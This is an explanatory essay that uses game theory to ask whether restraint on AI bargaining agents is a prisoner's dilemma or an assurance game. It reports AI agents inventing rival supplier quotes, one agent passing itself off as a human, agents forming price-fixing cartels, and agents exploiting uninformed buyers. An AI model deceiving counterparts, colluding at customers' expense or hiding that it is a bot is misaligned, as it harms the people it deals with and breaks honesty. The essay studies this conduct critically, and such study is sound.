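# Restraint on AI Agents as an Assurance Game among Users and Firms

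## What does it mean to call restraint on AI agents an assurance game?

An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps without asking a human to approve each one. People and firms now use agents to search for goods, negotiate prices and place orders. An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. Its *counterpart* is the person, firm or agent it deals with, and a *third party* is anyone else its conduct affects. For example, when a factory's purchasing agent bargains with a wholesaler's sales agent, the factory's customers are third parties.

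In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran an early trial with real goods in a small market among its staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Anthropic's model Claude bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human stepping in after the start.

A *restrained agent* will not deceive, exploit or harm counterparts and third parties, even when doing so would profit its principal. An *unrestrained agent* is free to do whatever serves its principal. In bargaining, for example, it might invent a rival offer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, saw this happen in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had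 "a competing distributor quoting lower", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, also made up competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Restraint also forbids an agent to hide that it is a bot. One agent in the staff market excused a late reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human online. The line did no damage because everyone in that market knew that agents were writing the messages, but a stranger could reasonably conclude that a person had sent it.

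The last case is exploiting an error, as when a sales agent misplaces a decimal point and the purchasing agent accepts the offer before anyone can correct it. Exploiting ignorance is similar. In an experiment from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that could have sold at $1.29 offered $1.95 to an uninformed buyer's agent as a "fair price".

A restrained agent can still bargain hard. It may open low, keep its principal's limit secret and walk away. It can also be a skilled negotiator. When Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model and others a weaker one, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, and skill alone can produce a gap like that. Restraint is also different from cooperation among agents. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Sellers' agents that cooperate in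 a cartel harm their counterparts, the customers.

### Two firms and two tables

Suppose Firm A buys machine parts, Firm B sells them, and each sends an agent to negotiate. Before the talks begin, each firm decides whether to restrain its agent, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for a firm, counting money and anything else its owners care about. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

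| | Firm B: restrained | Firm B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A: unrestrained** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents are restrained, each firm can rely on what the other's agent writes, the two settle quickly, and each firm gets 3. If only B's agent is unrestrained, it invents another buyer, A's agent raises its bid in good faith, and B gets 5 while A gets 0. In the bottom left cell, only A's agent is unrestrained. It invents a cheaper supplier, B believes it, and A gets 5 while B gets 0. If both are unrestrained, neither firm can trust what the other's agent writes. Staff must check every claim, some worthwhile deals fall through, and each firm gets 1.

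If Firm B restrains its agent, Firm A gets 3 by restraining its own and 5 by leaving it unrestrained. If B does not restrain its agent, A gets 0 with restraint and 1 without. A therefore does better without restraint whatever B does. The same is true for B, so each firm ends up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both used restraint. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation turned into an experiment in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for exploiting a restrained player (here 5), R is the reward for mutual restraint (3), P is the payoff when neither player is restrained (1), and S is the payoff for the player who is exploited (0).

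A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome from which no player would gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. The first table has only one, the outcome 1, 1, where neither firm is restrained. At 3, 3, either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by dropping restraint. At 0, 5 or 5, 0, the restrained firm could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by doing the same. At 1, 1, a firm that adopted restraint alone would see its payoff fall to 0.

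In a variant of this game, the only change is that mutual restraint is worth 6 to each firm instead of 3, perhaps because honest dealing brings repeat business or because the owners value it for its own sake.

| | Firm B: restrained | Firm B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: restrained** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A: unrestrained** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both firms show restraint, each gets 6, and a firm that drops restraint alone falls to 5, so neither has a reason to drop it. When neither shows restraint, each gets 1, and a firm that adopts it alone still falls to 0. The two outcomes in which only one firm shows restraint are as unstable as before. The game now has two stable outcomes, and mutual restraint is far better for both firms. Which outcome a firm should aim for depends on what it expects the other firm to do. This is an *assurance game*. With these numbers, restraint is a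 firm's better choice if it believes the chance that the other firm will show restraint is above one half. This cutoff is the firm's *belief threshold*.

When a firm is sure the other firm will be restrained, it has more reason to abandon restraint in the first table and a reason to keep it in the second. In the first table, a firm gains 1 by being unrestrained if it expects the other to be unrestrained, and 2 if it is sure the other will be restrained, so a promise of mutual restraint would need someone to enforce it. In the second, a firm that is sure of the other's restraint loses 1 by abandoning its own, so two firms that believed each other's promise would keep it without an enforcer.

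However, both firms have to be in the second situation. If mutual restraint is worth 6 to Firm A but still only 3 to Firm B, B will go unrestrained whatever A does, and A will do the same in self-defence if it knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mixed cases like this one. If one player ranks the outcomes selfishly and the other knows it, both end up with the bad result.

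### From Rousseau's hunters to Sen and Skyrms

The assurance game is older than game theory. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described one in his *Discourse on Inequality*, which the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* dates to 1755. He imagined early humans hunting a deer together. Each hunter knew that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare ran past, he would chase it, and once he caught it he would care little that his companions had lost their prey.

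In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms (2001), a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, assigns payoffs to the hunters' choices. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who goes after stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing if he hunts stag alone. Each hunter therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this structure a "stag hunt" or an "assurance game". Skyrms traces the second name to the economist Amartya Sen.

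*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) is about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, summarizes the two games in Sen's paper. In the *isolation paradox*, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by not contributing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone contributed. The *assurance problem* differs only in that each person does better by contributing if all the others contribute. If any of the others don't, each person still does better by not contributing. The change from 3 to 6 in the tables is the two-player form of this difference.

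Taken literally, Sen's condition is very demanding, because one holdout among a thousand firms would remove everyone else's reason for restraint. Skyrms quotes David Hume's much earlier remark on this difficulty, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people hardly could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a looser many-player version, in which cooperating is worthwhile once most others cooperate. That version fits bargaining better, because a firm meets its counterparts one at a time. A rare dishonest counterpart means some bad deals but doesn't affect the firm's deals with the others.

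The stag hunt owes much of its present standing to Skyrms, who wrote a book about it, *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003), and returned to it in a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009). The lecture shows how a small change can turn one game into another. Two men sit one behind the other in a rowing boat, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Each would row even if the other did not, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If they get back their two pairs of oars but no dinner is waiting, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

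The bargaining firms differ somewhat from Rousseau's hunters. A man who hunts hare gets 3 whether or not his companion stays at his post, whereas an unrestrained firm in the second table gets 5 from a restrained counterpart and only 1 from an unrestrained one. Skyrms allows for a small advantage of this sort and still calls the game a stag hunt, but here the advantage is large. The second table still meets the encyclopedia's definition, which requires only that R exceed both T and P and that T and P both exceed S. But an unrestrained firm profits when its counterpart trusts it, which a hare hunter does not, so the firm has a motive to look restrained that Rousseau's hunters lack.

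### The view and its rival

The assurance-game view holds that many users and firms are in the second table. They would accept restrained agents, and the disadvantages that come with them, if they were sure that others' agents were equally restrained, but they doubt it. A market full of lying agents would not be evidence against this view, because 1, 1 is an equilibrium in both tables, so decent firms that distrust each other behave the same way as selfish ones.

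*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this possibility formally. The material payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but some players are *conditional cooperators*, who are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to. They get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation, large enough that R + b exceeds T. Setting b = 3 turns the first table into the second. Players cannot see each other's preferences, so two conditional cooperators may fail to recognise each other and both act defensively. An agent that visibly cannot exploit anyone would help them, because its limits are credible whatever its principal wants. On this account, AI agents could make assurance easier to achieve than it is between human negotiators.

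According to the rival view, the first table describes most of the players who matter, and competition keeps it that way. Ao and Wu cite a 2023 argument by Dan Hendrycks that an AI system without firm constraints can behave responsibly whenever that is useful and can still take any other profitable action, so it should beat a system that has given those actions up. The argument does not require most people to be selfish. If unrestrained firms earn more, they can grow, cut prices and take customers from the others, and a scrupulous owner may then have to drop restraint or close. On this view, assurance does not help, because the firms that do the damage are those that gain by exploiting a counterpart's trust.

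Simulated businesses offer weak support for the claim that restraint costs money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive practices, apart from some price-fixing, and earned less. But honesty may have had little to do with the lower earnings, because the same post offers a technical explanation. At its highest setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning text as before, which forced it to condense its memory more than twice as often. It also underperformed on a separate test.

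In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training agents to earn more from bargaining made them stronger negotiators but less honest, as the rival view would predict. When buyer and seller were trained together, they came to bargain aggressively, which favoured the seller and left less total value than untrained agents had produced. This result partly fits both tables, which assign a low payoff when neither side shows restraint. However, the tables have both sides losing, and a seller who takes a larger share of a smaller total may be content with the result.

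### Users, deploying firms and model builders

The players here fall into three groups that face different choices. Individual users send an agent to buy a bicycle or dispute a bill. Their stakes are small, they may never deal with the other party again, and they may not notice how well their agent did. In the staff market, one seller's agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a weaker model in a parallel run sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic found that people with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. A user who cannot see such a loss will also hardly notice being exploited, and may choose an agent on conscience or convenience.

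Firms that deploy agents deal with the same counterparts repeatedly, keep accounts, answer to owners and have competitors. The tables can also describe competitors that never bargain with each other. For example, if two wholesalers sell to the same factories and only one wholesaler's agent misleads buyers, that wholesaler may take the other's business. A firm in that position needs assurance about its rivals as well as its counterparts. The sense of fairness that guides someone selling a used bicycle might not restrain a firm whose profits have just fallen.

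Firms that build models usually take no part in the bargaining, but they decide what the agents of millions of principals can do, and they compete for those principals. Ao and Wu note that builders already set different limits. OpenAI and Anthropic each combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can adjust, Google lets developers vary many content filters but always blocks certain core harms, and xAI puts more weight on user control within legal and safety limits. If a builder made all its agents show restraint, its customers could no longer make that choice themselves, but they could still move to another builder.

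Evidence about one group therefore may not hold for the others. An experiment in which students share money with strangers is most relevant to individual users, and less so to a purchasing department with a savings target. The Vending-Bench runs show what a builder's model does when its task is to make a profit, but not whether any shop owner would have wanted the lie about the competing distributor.

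## What decides whether restraint is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The two machine-parts firms' prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game once R, the payoff for mutual restraint, rose above T, the payoff for exploiting a restrained counterpart. Any other change has the same effect if it more than cancels the gain of 2 from cheating an honest counterpart and leaves the other payoffs in the same order.

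### Conscience and penalties

The owners' preferences can make restraint an assurance game. For that to happen here, the extra benefit b that Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators get from mutual restraint must be above 2, so that R + b exceeds T.

However, a firm whose b is only slightly above 2 still needs a lot of reassurance before honesty is worthwhile. If b is 2.5, the firm gains 0.5 by being honest with a restrained counterpart and loses 1 by being honest with an unrestrained one, so the chance of meeting restraint must be above two thirds. In general, this belief threshold is (P − S) / (P − S + R + b − T), which falls to one half when b is 3 and one fifth when b is 6. Two owners who are both conditional cooperators can therefore need very different amounts of reassurance.

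The benefit also has to depend on what the other side does. A "warm glow", the economists' term for the satisfaction of having done one's part regardless of others, doesn't quite turn Sen's isolation paradox into an assurance problem, although Hammond lists it among the ways to do so. Suppose restraint gives Firm A a glow worth 1.5 whatever Firm B does. If B is unrestrained, A gets 1.5 with restraint and 1 without, so it stays honest. If B is restrained, A gets 4.5 with restraint and 5 without, so it cheats. Firm A would be honest with a liar and cheat an honest counterpart, the reverse of conditional cooperation. A glow above 2 makes honesty the better choice in both cases, so the firm needs no assurance.

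A penalty can replace conscience. Suppose a firm pays f for exploiting a restrained counterpart and nothing for lying to a liar. T falls to 5 − f, which is below R once f is above 2. With f at 3, the payoffs are:

| | Firm B: restrained | Firm B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A: unrestrained** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Subtracting a penalty f of 3 from T produces an assurance game with a belief threshold of one half, just as adding a b of 3 to R does, because both change the comparison between T and R by the same amount. The two can also be combined, so if an owner's b is 1, any f above 1 is enough. A right to damages for a lie that the victim believed would work roughly like this penalty, since two firms that disbelieve each other have no such losses to claim. The firm will also discount the penalty by its chance of escaping it. If only one lie in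 ten is discovered, the damages have to exceed 20 to outweigh a gain of 2.

Repeated dealings can have the same effect. If one lie would end all trust between the firms, and the chance of another deal is always above one half, honesty earns more over time than cheating once.

A regulator could instead fine all unrestrained conduct, including lies told to liars. With a fine of 3, the payoffs become:

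| | Firm B: restrained | Firm B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A: unrestrained** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the previous table, but mutual lying is no longer stable. With a restrained counterpart, a firm gets 3 by being honest and 2 by lying. With an unrestrained one, it gets 0 by being honest and −2 by lying. Restraint is best whatever the other firm does, so beliefs about the other firm no longer matter. But the fine has to be large enough. If it is only 1.5, a firm gets 3.5 by lying to an honest counterpart, more than the 3 it gets by being honest, while mutual lying leaves each firm with −0.5, less than the 0 it would get by being honest. Each firm then does best by doing the opposite of the other, a game called "chicken", and one of them ends up exploiting the other.

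### Enforcement and expectations

In a prisoner's dilemma, the regulator has to keep fining firms that cheat. If the fines stop, cheating pays 5 again and each firm gains by returning to it, however long both have been honest. If the owners value mutual restraint at 6, the firms are in an assurance game and the fines can be temporary. Any fine above 1 makes honesty the better choice, and once each firm expects the other to be honest, neither gains by cheating after the regulator removes the fine.

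*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on a possible AI race between states, makes a similar distinction between commitment and verification. A working commitment device changes a player's payoffs so that cooperating is its better choice even against a defector. Verification leaves the payoffs as they are and lets each side see whether the other is complying. In an assurance game, that may be all the players need. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would only show a firm which counterparts it could safely exploit.

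Enforcement also covers only conduct that a rule can describe and someone can observe. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in prisoner's dilemmas with a second, hidden choice about how much effort to make. The agents could agree on a contract that software enforced, but the contract could not cover effort. Agents told to be selfish cooperated 82% of the time, yet averaged only about 39 on a 100-point measure of joint welfare, because they kept to the contract but shirked. Without the hidden choice, the welfare that selfish agents lost under an enforced contract fell from 60 points to 16, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, a ban on invented quotes in bargaining could leave an agent free to mislead by omission.

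### Agents that count the other side's losses

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents themselves need to care about others. In their model, an agent maximises u + λW, where u is its own payoff and W is the sum of all the players' payoffs. λ is the weight the agent puts on W, so an agent with λ = 0 is selfish.

In the machine-parts dilemma, W is 6 if both firms show restraint, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Against a restrained counterpart, restraint is worth 3 + 6λ and cheating 5 + 5λ, so the agent shows restraint only when λ is above 2. Against an unrestrained counterpart, restraint is worth 5λ and cheating 1 + 2λ, so the agent shows restraint when λ is above one third. Between those values, the agent cheats only restrained counterparts, as with the weaker warm glow, and above 2 it always shows restraint. No value of λ produces an assurance game here, because cheating a restrained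 counterpart destroys little value and mostly moves it from one firm to the other. If cheating a restrained counterpart yielded 3.5 instead of 5, it would destroy more value, and a λ of 0.5 would produce an assurance game.

Concern for others is therefore different from conditional cooperation. Unlike a conditional cooperator, an agent with a high λ stays honest even when it expects no other agent to, so others can exploit it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can bring down a group of prosocial ones, and they want ways to certify an agent's prosociality to its counterparts. Their model omits some of the factors that determine how restrained agents fare among unrestrained ones.

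Their experiments also tested agents told to maximise the group's total. In the dilemmas with hidden effort and no contract, these agents averaged 99.5 on the welfare measure, compared with 9 for uninstructed agents and 0 for agents told to be selfish. That result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. The estimates of λ from uninstructed play in the simpler games are more informative. λ was at or near zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. It was 4.1 or higher for the older GPT-4o, but that estimate is imprecise because GPT-4o's choices were the most erratic of the five. A principal who wants an agent to maximise the group's total probably has to instruct it to do so.

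### When both sides would rather exploit

So far, mutual restraint has been better for both firms than mutual lying (R > P). Huang and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a social dilemma. It holds for the two bargaining firms because each firm's lies harm the other, but it may fail when the harm falls on third parties.

Suppose two online shops share 1,000 customers and each uses a sales agent. A restrained agent earns $4 per customer. An unrestrained one invents shortages and fake discounts, and earns $6. If both shops use the same kind of agent, each serves 500 customers. If only one shop's agent is unrestrained, its false discounts draw 200 customers away from the other shop. The profits in dollars are:

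| | Shop B: restrained | Shop B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A: restrained** | 2,000, 2,000 | 1,200, 4,200 |
| **Shop A: unrestrained** | 4,200, 1,200 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Here T > P > R > S. Deceiving customers pays whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but each shop earns 3,000 when both deceive and only 2,000 when both are honest. Game theorists call this order "deadlock". If Shop A had a guarantee that Shop B's agent was restrained, it could earn 4,200 by deceiving customers. Both shops would turn down a binding agreement to be honest. Together, their customers pay at least $2,000 more than they would to honest agents, but the table leaves out their losses because customers are not players.

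Shops' agents have more reason to deceive customers if they care about each other's payoffs. In Huang and colleagues' model, joint welfare (W) counts only the players' payoffs and leaves out the customers'. The shops' joint profit is 4,000 when both are honest and 6,000 when both deceive, so a high λ, the weight agents put on W, would strengthen the case for deception. The price-fixing cartels in Andon Labs' simulations had the same flaw, because the agents cooperated with each other at customers' expense.

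The R > P condition also limits what a narrow penalty can achieve. Suppose a law protects honest competitors but not customers, and a shop that uses deception to take business from a restrained rival must pay 2,500. T drops to 1,700, below R, so mutual honesty becomes stable. But mutual deception is also stable, and both shops prefer it because it still earns each of them 3,000, more than R. If the owners can talk to each other, they have good reason to agree on it.

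A fine for each deceived customer works differently, because it lowers both T and P.

| Fine per deceived customer | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | Deadlock |
| $2.50 | 2,450 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1,200 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| $3.40 | 1,820 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 | Assurance game |
| $4.00 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

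With a fine of $2.50, the shops would now welcome a rule that bound them both, but each would still break an unenforced promise. Assurance that the other shop will show restraint is enough on its own only if the fine is between about $3.14 and $3.60. Changing the other numbers in the example would widen or narrow this range. In this example, though, a regulator who could set the fine that precisely might as well raise it a little further and make assurance unnecessary.

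Scruples about customers may not be enough either. If each owner's discomfort at deceiving customers lowers the payoff from deception by 1,500, then T is 2,700, R is 2,000, P is 1,500 and S is 1,200. Both owners prefer mutual honesty to mutual deception, but they are now in a prisoner's dilemma, so both deceive. The economist Kaushik Basu has studied the wider question of how far a group's members are responsible for what the group does. In *The Samaritan's Curse: Moral Individuals and Immoral Groups*, Basu (2020) asks what would happen if a group's selfish members became moral.

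### The race between AI developers

Papers on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the work that now takes human thought, disagree about the same payoffs. Some of the papers concern superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Most treat states as the players, usually the United States and China, and assume each steers its own companies. Restraint here means developing AI more slowly and carefully, or not building the most powerful systems at all.

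*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of the system. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

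For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. The left side of the formula is then 2. If c is 1, accelerating alone yields 7 and mutual caution 6, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each. If c is 3, accelerating alone yields 5 and mutual caution still yields 6, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. Accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the country then bears c whatever it does.

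Despite its title, the report allows for both games and does not specify how large c is. It also assumes that R exceeds P, because when both countries accelerate, each loses c and its chance of winning stays at one half. This assumption is reasonable if the danger is a catastrophe that would also hit the countries racing. The shops had no such reason for restraint, because their customers bore the harm.

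Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma because they think T, the payoff for racing alone, is lower than the payoff for mutual restraint. They accept the main premise of the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, they argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, losing control of the system would be disastrous for its owner, and whoever runs it at home could override democratic checks. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. On the reading that fits their argument, a lone racer gets 2 and the state that holds back gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

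Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same game in steps. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma as they think supporters of racing see it, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 0. They first lower P to 1 because a mutual race could end in catastrophe. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since T remains above R. Next they lower T to 3, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so the winner may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Finally they raise R to 5 for the benefits of cooperation, which makes it an assurance game. They intend only the order of the numbers to be taken seriously, and that order changes only when they revise T and R. They apply the risk of catastrophe only to P, but it should lower T as well, as it does in the RAND model, because a reckless project is dangerous even if only one state runs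 it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simpler model in which the type of game depends on the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when that probability is below 10% and an assurance game when it is above 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival.

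The most common argument for racing, that if one side stops the other will win, is a claim about S, the payoff of the side that stops alone. A lower S raises the belief threshold because it makes trusting a rival riskier, but it can't turn an assurance game into a dilemma. In the post's model, with a 20% chance of losing control, a state should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above about 44%. If losing the race is twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to about 55%. To show that no agreement could hold without enforcement, supporters of racing need to show that a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

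According to the post, a deadlock can also arise, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. This happens if losing is less bad than winning is good and the risk of losing control is very low. Someone who expects AGI to be safe and its benefits to spread widely may see the race this way rather than as a problem of trust.

Repetition helps less in this race than in ordinary trade, because the arrival of AGI ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that caution can still last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other, and finds that repeated play, new weapons and the option of striking first all make the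 competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten everyone.

Most of these models treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states, one of them ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and don't rate the harm from catastrophe very highly, both race. If they rate the harm higher, they can reach an assurance game, and at the highest ratings both pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. Assurance can't solve that case, because the leader's restraint is what gives its rival that chance.

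## How can one tell a wish for assurance from a wish to free-ride?

Support for a rule that restrains every AI agent does not show which game its supporters are in. The machine-parts firms would vote for it in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because in both they prefer mutual restraint to mutual lying. Their behaviour would differ only if the rule bound everyone else but exempted them.

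### Three questions

A test therefore needs three questions. Would you choose a restrained agent if no rule bound anyone else? Would you accept a rule that bound everyone, including you? Would you still choose a restrained agent if a rule bound everyone except you? The firms' answers follow from the payoffs in the two tables.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Restraint if nobody else is bound** | No (0 against 1) | No (0 against 1) |
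| **2. A rule for everyone** | Yes (3 against 1) | Yes (6 against 1) |
| **3. Restraint if only the others are bound** | No (3 against 5) | Yes (6 against 5) |

Only the third question separates a wish for assurance from a wish to free-ride. The first two identify people who are in neither game. Someone who answers yes to the first would be restrained even if others lied, and players who answer no to the second are like the two online shops, which earned more when both deceived their customers.

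The third question has to include the conditions that nobody would find out or retaliate, and that the others would stay restrained whatever the respondent did. Otherwise a free rider with a reputation to protect could honestly answer yes.

The table below shows two invented groups of 1,000 respondents.

| Answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 | Likely preference | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
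| Yes, yes, yes | Restraint whatever others do | 80 | 80 |
| No, yes, yes | Restraint if others are restrained | 480 | 180 |
| No, yes, no | Free-riding | 270 | 570 |
| Yes, yes, no | Restraint only among the unrestrained | 20 | 20 |
| No, no, no | No restraint for anyone | 150 | 150 |

In both groups, 850 people support a universal rule and only 100 would go first. Of the other 750 supporters, 480 are waiting for assurance in Group X but only 180 in Group Y, where the remaining 570 want a rule because it would stop everyone else from cheating them. A pollster who asked only about support and going first would get the same results from both groups, and might wrongly conclude that all 750 were waiting for assurance.

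The groups also need different remedies. If the belief threshold is one half, voluntary restraint can last among Group X's 480 conditional cooperators, because 560 of the 1,000 people would then be restrained and each cooperator would probably meet a restrained counterpart. In Group Y, at most 280 would be restrained, so the conditional cooperators would abandon restraint, and only enforcement could keep most people restrained. Even in Group X, 440 people would exploit a restrained counterpart if they could.

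### Fear and greed

Psychologists and economists who study cooperation call the two motives for defecting *fear* and *greed*. Fear is the worry that the other side will exploit you, and P − S measures what you would lose. Greed is the wish to exploit the other side, and T − R measures what you would gain. In the firms' assurance game, T − R is negative, so fear is the only reason to lie.

Experimenters can separate the two motives by removing one at a time. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, asked people to contribute to a group effort that would fail without enough contributions. Some had a money-back guarantee if the effort failed, which removed the fear of wasting a contribution. Others faced a "fair share" rule that made everyone pay if the effort succeeded, which removed the chance to profit from other people's contributions. In three replications,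 people contributed no more with the guarantee than with neither rule, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly.

The researchers had expected this. If a guarantee seems likely to persuade the others to contribute, each person can expect the effort to succeed without them and so has less reason to contribute. Participants' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, but didn't account for the whole result. For the machine-parts firms, insurance against a counterpart's lies would work like the money-back guarantee. It could raise S from 0 to 1, but each firm would still gain 2 by cheating an honest counterpart.

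In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied S and T separately. Students and online workers played eight prisoner's dilemmas and did not learn the other player's choices until the end. In a second study, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives the share who cooperated in three of the games, all with R at 500 points and P at 200.

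| | T | S | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| More to fear | 600 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| More to gain by exploiting | 800 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |

Among people who played all eight games, greed mattered more than fear. T rose by 200 points while S fell by only 70, so the raw effects are not quite comparable, but greed also mattered more in proportional terms. When the gain from exploitation rose by a tenth of T, cooperation fell by about 4 percentage points among students and 5 among online workers. When the loss from being exploited rose by a tenth of P, cooperation fell by less than 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

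However, when each person played a single game, neither motive had a significant effect. Players who see eight games in a row may notice changes in the temptation and respond to them. Only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, clearly raised cooperation in both studies.

The economist Friederike Mengel had come to a different view, based on 96 prisoner's dilemmas played by more than 3,500 people in six countries. Mengel explains in the World Economic Forum's *What stops us cooperating?* (2019) that cooperation was high whenever the game carried little risk. In a post for the LSE, Mengel concludes that the risk of being the "sucker", not greed, usually stops people from cooperating. If so, assurance would solve much of the problem.

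Gächter and colleagues re-analysed 73 games from Mengel's data and found that fear had a strong effect across all of them. Its effect was not significant in the 36 games that were true prisoner's dilemmas and in which mutual cooperation produced the largest total payoff, as it does for the machine-parts firms. Greed had no significant effect in those 36 games either, but so small a sample could easily miss a real effect of either motive. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that both motives predicted behaviour across four games, and Gächter and colleagues read those results as showing a larger effect of greed.

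The two motives are also hard to separate because people fear each other's greed. In the eight-game study, participants expected less cooperation from the other player when T was higher. Accounting for those expectations reduced the measured effect of temptation among students by about a fifth.

### Players who already know

A sequential prisoner's dilemma, the laboratory version of the third question, is a cleaner test because it removes the second mover's uncertainty about what the other player will do. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before replying. If the first player cooperates, the second has no reason to fear being exploited, so a selfish reply must come from greed or a mistake.

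In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), Baader, Gächter and colleagues ran eight such games with 106 online workers and 143 students. Each participant stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, and one randomly drawn game determined their pay. The figures are averages over all eight games.

| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Online workers | Students |
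|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 38% | 37% |
| Defect | Defect | 45% | 53% |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 12% | 7% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5% | 3% |

The two rows in which players returned cooperation add up to 50% for the online workers and 44% for the students. These results give some support to both views of restraint, because a large minority wanted only assurance, and about as many people or more exploited a partner who had already trusted them.

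But more than 70% of participants changed their strategy at least once in the eight games. Among the online workers, 13% were conditional cooperators in every game, and another 13% were always free riders.

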